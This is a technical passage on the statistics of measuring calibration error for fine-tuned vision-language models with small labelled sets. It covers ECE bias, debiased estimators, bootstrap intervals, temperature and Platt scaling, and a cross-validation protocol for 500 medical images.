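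A team that plans to use a tuned LVLM in several hospitals should therefore keep all the images from at least one hospital out of training, and compare the original and tuned models on them. Testing only on images from the tuning hospital could miss poor calibration at the others. In the retinal comparison, every model had an ECE below 6 points on the dataset it was tuned on, but those tuned on Messidor had ECEs of 15 to 34 points on the other datasets.

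## What a small labelled set can establish

A team with 500 labelled images has to divide them between training the model, correcting its confidence and testing the result. If few are left for testing, the measured ECE will be imprecise and, on average, too high, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

### Why a perfect model scores above zero

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 200 test questions, and each answer has an 80% chance of being right. A researcher sorts the answers by confidence into ten bins of 20. The expected number of right answers per bin is 16, but only about one bin in five will have exactly 16. A bin with 14 or 18 right answers has a gap of 0.10 between accuracy and confidence. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

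Let $b$ be the number of answers in a bin and $p$ the chance that each is right. The number of right answers, $X$, follows a binomial distribution, and the expected ECE is its mean absolute deviation divided by $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{X}{b} - p\right| = \frac{2m}{b}\binom{b}{m}p^{m}(1-p)^{b-m+1} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi b}}$$

Here $m$ is the first whole number above $bp$. With $b = 20$ and $p = 0.8$, $m$ is 17 and the exact formula gives 0.070. Under the approximation, halving this error takes four times as many answers.

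| Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model, ten equal bins | 60% right | 80% right | 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 answers | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| 500 answers | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| 5,000 answers | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.008 |

On a small labelled set, higher accuracy lowers the measured expected calibration error (ECE) even if the model is perfectly calibrated. If fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60% to 95% and the model was perfectly calibrated throughout, ECE measured on 200 answers would still fall by 0.05 on average.

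Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same bias by simulation. They gave a perfectly calibrated model confidences like those of a real image classifier, drew a million samples of 200 answers each, and consistently measured large calibration errors. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. There is no bias for a model that is certain of every answer and right 80% of the time. Its confidence can never fall below its measured accuracy, so its measured ECE averages exactly 0.20, which is its true ECE.

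This matters when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. If training made that overconfident model perfectly calibrated without changing its accuracy, the measured ECE would fall from 0.20 to about 0.07, which understates the improvement. Comparisons between two fairly well-calibrated models are affected more. For example, *LLM-as-Jev* reported ECEs of 0.057 and 0.070 on 231 text decisions. With ten equal bins and 80% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model would average about 0.065 on a set of that size.

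Binning can also make the estimated error too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, recalibrated an image classifier and measured its remaining error on 25,000 ImageNet pictures. The estimate was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the real error was at least twice as large. Using fewer bins reduces noise but hides more of the real error. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set, and that bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

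### Removing the bias

A debiased estimate subtracts the part of each gap that chance would be expected to produce. For squared gaps, Kumar and colleagues use an estimator from weather forecasting:

$$\widehat{\text{CE}^2} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left[(c_k - a_k)^2 - \frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k - 1}\right]$$

Bin $k$ has $n_k$ answers, mean confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$. The correction for sampling noise subtracts $a_k(1 - a_k)/(n_k - 1)$ from the squared gap, $(c_k - a_k)^2$. If a bin has 20 answers with a mean confidence of 0.80, and 14 are right, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.7 × 0.3 / 19, or 0.0111, so nothing is left after the subtraction. If 350 of 500 answers were right at the same mean confidence, the squared gap would be the same but the correction would be only 0.0004, so nearly all of the squared gap would remain.

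*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends debiased estimates for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests using the plain estimate reject well-calibrated models too often. A debiased estimate can be slightly negative, which means only that the test found no calibration error.

Kumar and colleagues also propose a debiased version of ordinary ECE, which they call a heuristic. It simulates new accuracies for each bin around the observed ones, measures how much this extra noise raises ECE, and subtracts the increase. It corrects too little when a model is well calibrated, because the observed gaps it starts from already contain noise. For a perfectly calibrated model it removes only about two-fifths of the bias, so the 0.070 in the table would become about 0.04.

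A simple simulation shows how large an ECE can arise by chance. For each test answer, the team draws "right" or "wrong" at random, using the model's own confidence as the probability of "right", and then calculates ECE. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model with those confidences would produce. A measured ECE inside this range is not evidence of miscalibration.

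### Intervals from paired questions

Even an unbiased figure varies with the choice of test questions. Bootstrapping estimates this variation by repeatedly resampling the test set with replacement and recalculating the figure each time. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026), for example, uses 2,000 resamples to compute 95% intervals for the calibration of multimodal models.

To compare two models, a team should test both on the same sample of questions and record their answers to each one. Suppose the original model gets 140 of 200 questions right and the tuned one gets 160, with 30 answers changing from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Treating the two scores as independent gives a gain of 10 percentage points, plus or minus 8.4. Pairing the answers narrows the margin to plus or minus 6.0, because both models get many of the same questions right or wrong.

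Bootstrapping increases the bias in ECE because each resample adds a second round of noise. For the perfect model in the first example, the resampled ECEs would average about 0.10, compared with about 0.07 for the original estimate. The bias also doesn't cancel when models are compared, because its size differs between them. It is better to compute the debiased estimate on the original test set, use the resamples only to estimate its standard deviation, and report an interval of roughly two standard deviations on each side. The signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) and the Brier score are simple averages, so ordinary bootstrap intervals work well for them.

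### Why one training run is not enough

A bootstrap interval estimates how much one trained model's results might vary with different questions, but not how much they might vary if the model were trained again. The random seed sets the starting values of LoRA's matrices and the order of the examples, and with a few hundred images these can noticeably change the results.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* shows how large this variation can be in text-only models. For Llama 3.1-8B on translation, the prediction-rejection ratio of average token probability rose by 0.092 after fine-tuning, but the reported spread was 0.107, so a single run could easily have shown a decrease.

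Three seeds are better than one but still give a wide interval. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% interval for the average is plus or minus 2.5$s$ with three runs and about half that, 1.2$s$, with five.

### Temperature scaling step by step

Labels that a team does not use for training or testing can correct the model's confidence. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the $K$ possible answers by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

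$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

1. Run the finished model on labelled images that it did not train on, and record its score for every option. For an LVLM answering with a letter, the log probabilities of the letters can serve as scores.
2. Choose a value of $T$, calculate the probabilities and work out the average log loss on the right answers.
3. Repeat this for other values and keep the $T$ with the lowest loss.
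4. Divide the scores for all new questions by that $T$.

Scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1 give the first option a confidence of 0.83. With a temperature of $T = 2$, its confidence falls to 0.58, but the model still chooses it. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

The chosen $T$ is the one that minimises the loss. For example, a model that chooses between two answers whose scores always differ by 3 has a confidence of 0.95. If 80% of its answers on the held-out set are right, the loss is lowest at $T = 2.16$, which reduces confidence to 0.80 and the loss from 0.65 to 0.50.

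Stated confidence and sample agreement don't provide a score for each option. A team can calibrate them with Platt scaling, which replaces the confidence $c$ with $1/(1+e^{-(\alpha c+\beta)})$ and fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the same way.

### How many labels the correction needs

In the two-option example, the corrected confidence equals the share of held-out answers that were right, so any sampling error in that share becomes an error in confidence. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the share is 0.057 with 50 labels, 0.040 with 100 and 0.028 with 200. Fifty labels are therefore enough to correct an overconfidence of 0.20 quite well, but too few to correct one of 0.03.

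*An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested calibration with small labelled sets on 35 untuned models, including CLIP and similar models but no LVLMs like LLaVA. With temperature scaling, ECE levelled off after 40 to 50 labelled images, close to its value with the full calibration set. Three of the four test sets came from collections with 345 or 1,000 classes, so most of those classes had no image among the 50. Temperature scaling can work with so few images because it fits only one number. Vector scaling, which fits separate numbers for each class, needed about 5,000 images.

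The results are averages over ten random draws of the calibration images. A team has only one draw, so the temperature it fits could be further off than average.

Tu and colleagues also fitted temperatures on images they had generated with a text-to-image model, so they needed no hand labelling. This lowered average ECE from 0.17 to 0.07 on sketches of ImageNet objects. The idea is attractive for a team with few labels, but generated X-rays or tissue images might differ from real ones in ways that affect the model's confidence.

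Newer work on LVLMs supports the general finding but suggests using somewhat more labels. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* applied Platt scaling to the stated confidence of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT. Averaged over the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ECE fell from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. AUROC stayed the same because Platt scaling preserves the order of the confidences.

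The study varied the number of labels from 10 to 400 for its own method, which adds a score for how poorly the image supports the answer. Most of the benefit came with 10 to 25 labels, and results were stable with 100 to 200.

After Platt scaling, the study's calibration error on closed questions was 0.038 with bins of equal width and 0.109 with bins of equal count. Models tend to output the same few confidence values. Bins of equal count split answers with identical confidence into several groups, and each group adds its own chance gap between confidence and accuracy. Much of the difference could therefore be noise.

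*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to five confidence measures, using 20% of the labels in each of five visual question sets. Average ECE on the remaining questions was between 0.029 and 0.052. For every measure, ECE was highest on VQA-RAD, a small radiology set, as we would expect from the upward bias.

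The number of labels needed also depends on how often the model is wrong. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, studied text-only models on school mathematics and found that 50 labels already brought large improvements. Harder questions needed fewer labels. Overconfidence shows up only in errors, which are more common on harder questions. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 82% of the questions in GSM8K and 35% of those in the harder GSMHard, so 50 random answers would include about nine errors from GSM8K and 33 from GSMHard.

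The correction can fail when a model is very accurate. If 95% of the model's answers are right, a set of 50 labelled answers has an 8% chance of containing no errors. Without errors, the log loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the fitted temperature pushes the model's confidence to 100% on every answer.

Ma and colleagues also found that corrections often transfer badly between datasets and between models. An isotonic regression fitted to Llama on GSMHard raised Llama's ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. One fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same questions by 0.458. A fine-tuned model therefore needs its own temperature, even if the original model has one.

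### Calibrating on the training labels instead

Holding back 100 labels to fit a temperature leaves fewer for training. In *Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Machireddy and Krishnan (2025) consider this reduction too large when labels are scarce. They trained CLIP using only the training images, with an extra loss term that penalises uncertainty on right answers and certainty on wrong ones.

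A model soon stops making mistakes on its training images. In one study, wrong answers became rare after a few iterations, so the researchers gave the remaining ones more weight. This keeps the loss balanced, but it doesn't provide examples of the errors the model will make on new images. Held-out labelled images reveal such errors, and fitting a single temperature takes few of these images, so holding some back is usually the better use of a small set.

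### The untuned model needs a temperature too

Most studies compare a fine-tuned model with the original as released. If the original is overconfident, they attribute to SFT a correction that fitting one number, the temperature, might have made. The fairer comparison is with the original after temperature scaling, which requires no training.

SFT greatly reduced the ECE of Yaldiz and colleagues' text-only 1.7B model on CommonsenseQA, almost entirely by lowering its confidence. But a temperature above 1 would also have brought average confidence down towards accuracy, so the fall in ECE does not show that SFT did anything temperature scaling could not.

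The benefit of temperature scaling, which fits a single number, varies widely. In Ma and colleagues' tests of five models on three datasets, it reduced the ECE of answer-token probability by 20% to 85%. It can also increase calibration error. *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes this happening to an image classifier that was already fairly well calibrated, even at the temperature with the lowest log loss. A team should therefore report the original model with and without temperature scaling.

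This baseline requires held-out labels, but a team that fine-tunes on a small set needs them anyway to decide when to stop training, and it can use the same labels to set the temperature. The baseline may be too strict for a team with no labels to spare, since SFT may correct confidence without any held-out labels.

Unlike temperature scaling, SFT can also raise accuracy and separate right answers from wrong ones much better, which would show up as a higher AUROC.

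### A protocol for 500 labelled images

A single split of 500 images into 300 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing would leave only 100 test answers. Rotating these roles so that each image is tested once gives 500.

1. Divide the images at random into five groups of 100. If several images come from one patient, keep them in the same group.
2. Fine-tune on three groups. Use the fourth to choose the checkpoint with the lowest log loss and then to fit its temperature. Fit the original model's temperature on the same group.
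3. Test on the fifth group, using the same prompt and answer format for both models.
4. Rotate the groups until each has been the test group once, then repeat the whole procedure with four more seeds.

This takes 25 short training runs. Each makes five passes over 300 images in batches of 32, so all 25 together need about 1,200 updates, fewer than Xie and colleagues used for their one model.

The team should compare four versions: the original and the tuned model, each with and without its temperature. For each version it should report:

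- accuracy and the signed gap;
- the debiased squared calibration error, using five bins with equal numbers of answers;
- ECE, with the range that a perfectly calibrated model would produce;
- AUROC and the Brier score, with histograms split by correctness.

The team should report differences between versions with paired bootstrap intervals, resampling images (or patients) and keeping each one's answers from all seeds together. It should also list the results for each seed. The five rounds share much of their training data, so the intervals will be somewhat too narrow, and one that only just excludes zero is weak evidence of a difference.

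| Conclusion | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Better calibration | The tuned model, without a temperature, has a lower calibration error than the original with one, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. |
| No more than a temperature would do | The tuned model's calibration error is lower than the untouched original's by more than the fixed-confidence test predicts, but not lower than that of the original with a temperature. |
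| Higher accuracy only | Accuracy rises, and the calibration error falls by no more than the fixed-confidence test predicts, or does not fall at all. AUROC does not rise. |
| Neither | The intervals for the changes in accuracy, calibration error and AUROC all include zero. |

A higher AUROC is a separate finding, whatever happened to calibration.

Suppose the original model is 95% confident and 70% accurate, and temperature scaling reduces its overconfidence from 25 points to one. After fine-tuning, the model is 84% confident and 80% accurate, which leaves it overconfident by four points. The gap would have been 15 points if confidence had stayed at 95%, so fine-tuning improved the confidence values. But temperature scaling reduced overconfidence at least as well, so the result belongs in the second row of the table.

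Even with 500 test answers, the signed gap has a margin of error of about 3.5 points at 80% accuracy. A typical calibration error has to be about 0.045 for the debiased estimate to be two standard deviations above zero, compared with about 0.07 for 200 answers. The protocol could show that fine-tuning removed 20 points of overconfidence, but it could not reliably distinguish a model with a calibration error of 0.03 from one with 0.05.
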